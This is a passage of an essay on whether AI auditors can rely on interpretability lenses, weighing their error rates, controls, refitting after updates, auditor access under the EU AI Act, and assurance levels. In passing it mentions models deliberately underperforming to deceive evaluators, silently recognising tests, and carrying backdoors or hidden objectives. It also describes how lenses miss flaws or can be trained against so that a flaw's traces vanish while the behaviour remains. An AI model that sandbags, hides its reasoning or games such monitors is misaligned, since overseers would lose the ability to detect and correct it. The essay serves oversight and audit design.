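| The word list and when the auditor fixed it | A list chosen after seeing the readouts will naturally match them |
| The controls | Clean models, honest transcripts and unrelated words show how often false alarms occur |
| Whether other lenses agree | Different decoders often disagree about individual cases |
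| A confirming intervention | A model may not use a concept that a lens can decode |
| Known blind spots | These include concepts of several tokens and behaviour that bypasses the lens directions |

Fixing the word list in advance matters even with good controls. Suppose an auditor tries twenty word lists on a clean model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one list will flag the model. If the auditor reports only that list, the false alarm will look like a real finding.

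Dalton's experiments on Olmo 3 show why the intervention is needed. Classifiers had decoded carried digits in the model, and Dalton used a learned method to try to swap the carry between 64 pairs of new problems. The swap produced the exact predicted answer in only one case for the version before reinforcement learning and eight for the version after it. Copying whole states between problems, at a layer and positions chosen on other examples, never produced the predicted answer. These failures don't prove that the models ignored the carry, because the interventions may have targeted the wrong place. But an auditor couldn't have justified claiming that the models used it from the classifier results alone.

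A responsible claim about a clean result might read: "On 2,000 coding transcripts from this version, our lens flagged no more cases than on the clean control, and it found all 60 flaws of this kind that we had planted." This is far weaker than "the model does not cheat", but another team could repeat the test and get a result that contradicts it. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims like this one.

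### Every update can change the lens

If an update changes how a model's later layers respond to a direction, a tuned or Jacobian lens fitted to the old version may keep decoding that direction as "fraud" when it no longer relates to fraud. The updated model may also start to represent fraud along a direction that the old lens decodes as something else. The logit lens needs no fitting, but an update can still make it more or less accurate.

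If the lens is refitted after an update and "fraud" then appears less often, either the model or the lens may be responsible, so auditors should apply both the old and new lenses to both versions of the model. If the word appears less often in the updated model with both lenses, a change in the model's states is the more likely cause.

Fitting a new lens takes fairly little work, but in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda recommends checking each one on questions that the model can answer and whose intermediate steps are known. An auditor who estimated error rates from 60 planted flaws would also have to plant them again in the updated model or show that the old results still apply. For frequently updated models, these checks could take much more work than fitting the lens.

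### Auditors need to see inside the model

Even the logit lens requires the model's internal states and its unembedding. Fitting a Jacobian lens also requires gradients, and a swap requires changing the states while the model runs. The public interfaces to most leading models provide text and, at best, the probabilities of a few tokens. An outside auditor with only this access might therefore study an open model instead and hope the results carry over.

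*Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper by researchers at Meta, tested part of this idea by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, the researchers recorded how strongly it favoured one answer and how much this preference changed when they removed one sentence at a time. They measured agreement between two models as the share of variation in one model's scores that the other's could explain, where 1 is perfect agreement.

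| What they compared | Median for all pairs | Median for an open and a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for yes or no | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Models therefore agreed on the answers more than on which sentences mattered. Part of the gap arises because two models can score well on answer agreement merely by separating the yes questions from the no questions. Accounting for the correct answer narrowed the gap, and the gap reversed on questions that both models got right. Even so, an open model typically explained less than half of the variation in how a closed model responded to losing a sentence.

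Agreement between models' internals was also misleading. Average attention to each sentence was similar across the open models, with a median agreement of 0.90, but an open model's attention explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in how closed models responded to removing the sentences. Finding the same internal pattern in several open models is therefore weak evidence about what drives a closed model's responses.

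The study covers classification tasks and did not test whether hidden flaws show up in a stand-in's lens readouts. There is reason to doubt that they would, because a backdoor or hidden objective usually comes from a particular model's training, and the stand-in may not have it. Auditors can use open models to develop their methods, but they need access to the model they are auditing.

Auditors can have access to a model without receiving a copy of its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends secure environments where auditors can run tests but cannot take the model away. It describes a trial of such a system by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in production.

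### What laws and assurance schemes require

European law now gives regulators enough access to use a lens. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model either to judge compliance when other information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

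The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes what such access may include. The Commission can ask for model weights and for access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which would cover reading a state with a lens and swapping one concept for another. It can also require a company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation does not specify what kind of evidence evaluators should collect.

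The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more to do with evidence. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations and gradients "as appropriate", and the same standard applies to independent external evaluators. They must also try to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming.

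The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and model organisms, but not interpretability. The list is open-ended, so a company could submit lens results if they met the code's general requirements for validity and reproducibility. The code also gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as one possible safety measure, but does not require them.

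The code requires companies to justify why they consider the risks acceptable, not to certify that a model never does something. The justification must include a safety margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The margin must account for the past accuracy of similar assessments, so a company that relied on a lens would have good reason to report the lens's error rates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories benefit from a presumption that they comply with the AI Act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

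*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and gives evidence from model internals a definite role. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ in how much an auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Length of audit | Role of model internals | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | None beyond output scores and written reasoning | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Helping to investigate deliberate underperformance and other hidden behaviour | $1 million or more |
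| AAL-3 | Several years | Comprehensive interpretability research with full access to the model | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, plus checks on hardware and records | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. At AAL-3, certifications would automatically lapse after a material change. Similarly, a lens needs to be checked again after each update.

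The higher levels are mainly designed to exclude deception by the company, such as secret training runs or selective disclosure. Even a completely honest company may not know about a flaw in its model. The paper acknowledges that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques could remain even at AAL-3. It also doesn't specify an interpretability method or an acceptable error rate, so auditors could interpret "comprehensive interpretability research" very differently.

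Of these texts, only the proposal for the higher assurance levels makes evidence from a model's internals part of an audit, and that proposal isn't binding. The European rules provide the access needed to collect such evidence and allow its use, but they don't require auditors to use it.

### Should auditors use readouts now?

Auditors have reason to use readouts because good behaviour in a test and written reasoning can both mislead them. A readout can also be wrong, but often for different reasons, so it may reveal something the other methods miss. If the Jacobian lens indicated that a model had recognised a test without saying so, Nanda would become moderately more confident that it had. Nanda also sees such methods as a backup for monitoring written reasoning, because more capable models may be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

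Using the lenses routinely would also help establish their error rates. If auditors recorded every flag and what the follow-up test found, they would gradually learn how many flags are real. They would learn much less about misses unless they also examined a random sample of the unflagged cases.

The main argument against using readouts is that people may trust the results too much. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they list false confidence among the risks of this kind of research. A regulator who sees that a company has examined its model's internals might ask for fewer other tests, even if the examination could not have found the relevant problem. Work on readouts also uses time and money that auditors could spend on testing behaviour.

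Making a clean readout a condition of release would also favour models whose flaws the lens misses. Suppose a lens misses a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, and a developer keeps retraining the model without removing the flaw. The chance that a flawed version passes within ten attempts is 65 per cent. The developer doesn't have to intend this, since choosing the version with the cleanest readouts has the same effect. Training directly against the lens could be worse, because it might remove the words that reveal the flaw and leave the behaviour.

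Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping their word lists and planted cases secret from the developer. They could deposit the list with a third party before the audit and publish it afterwards, which would also prove they had fixed it in advance. The Commission's power to switch off logging would help for the same reason.

A sensible rule for now is to let a suspicious readout trigger further tests, and even delay a release while auditors run them, but never to let a clean readout replace another test. Under this rule, a company that runs lenses on its own model can only make its position worse, so it has a reason not to run them. Outside auditors would therefore have to run the lenses, or the rules would have to require companies to run them and report all the results.
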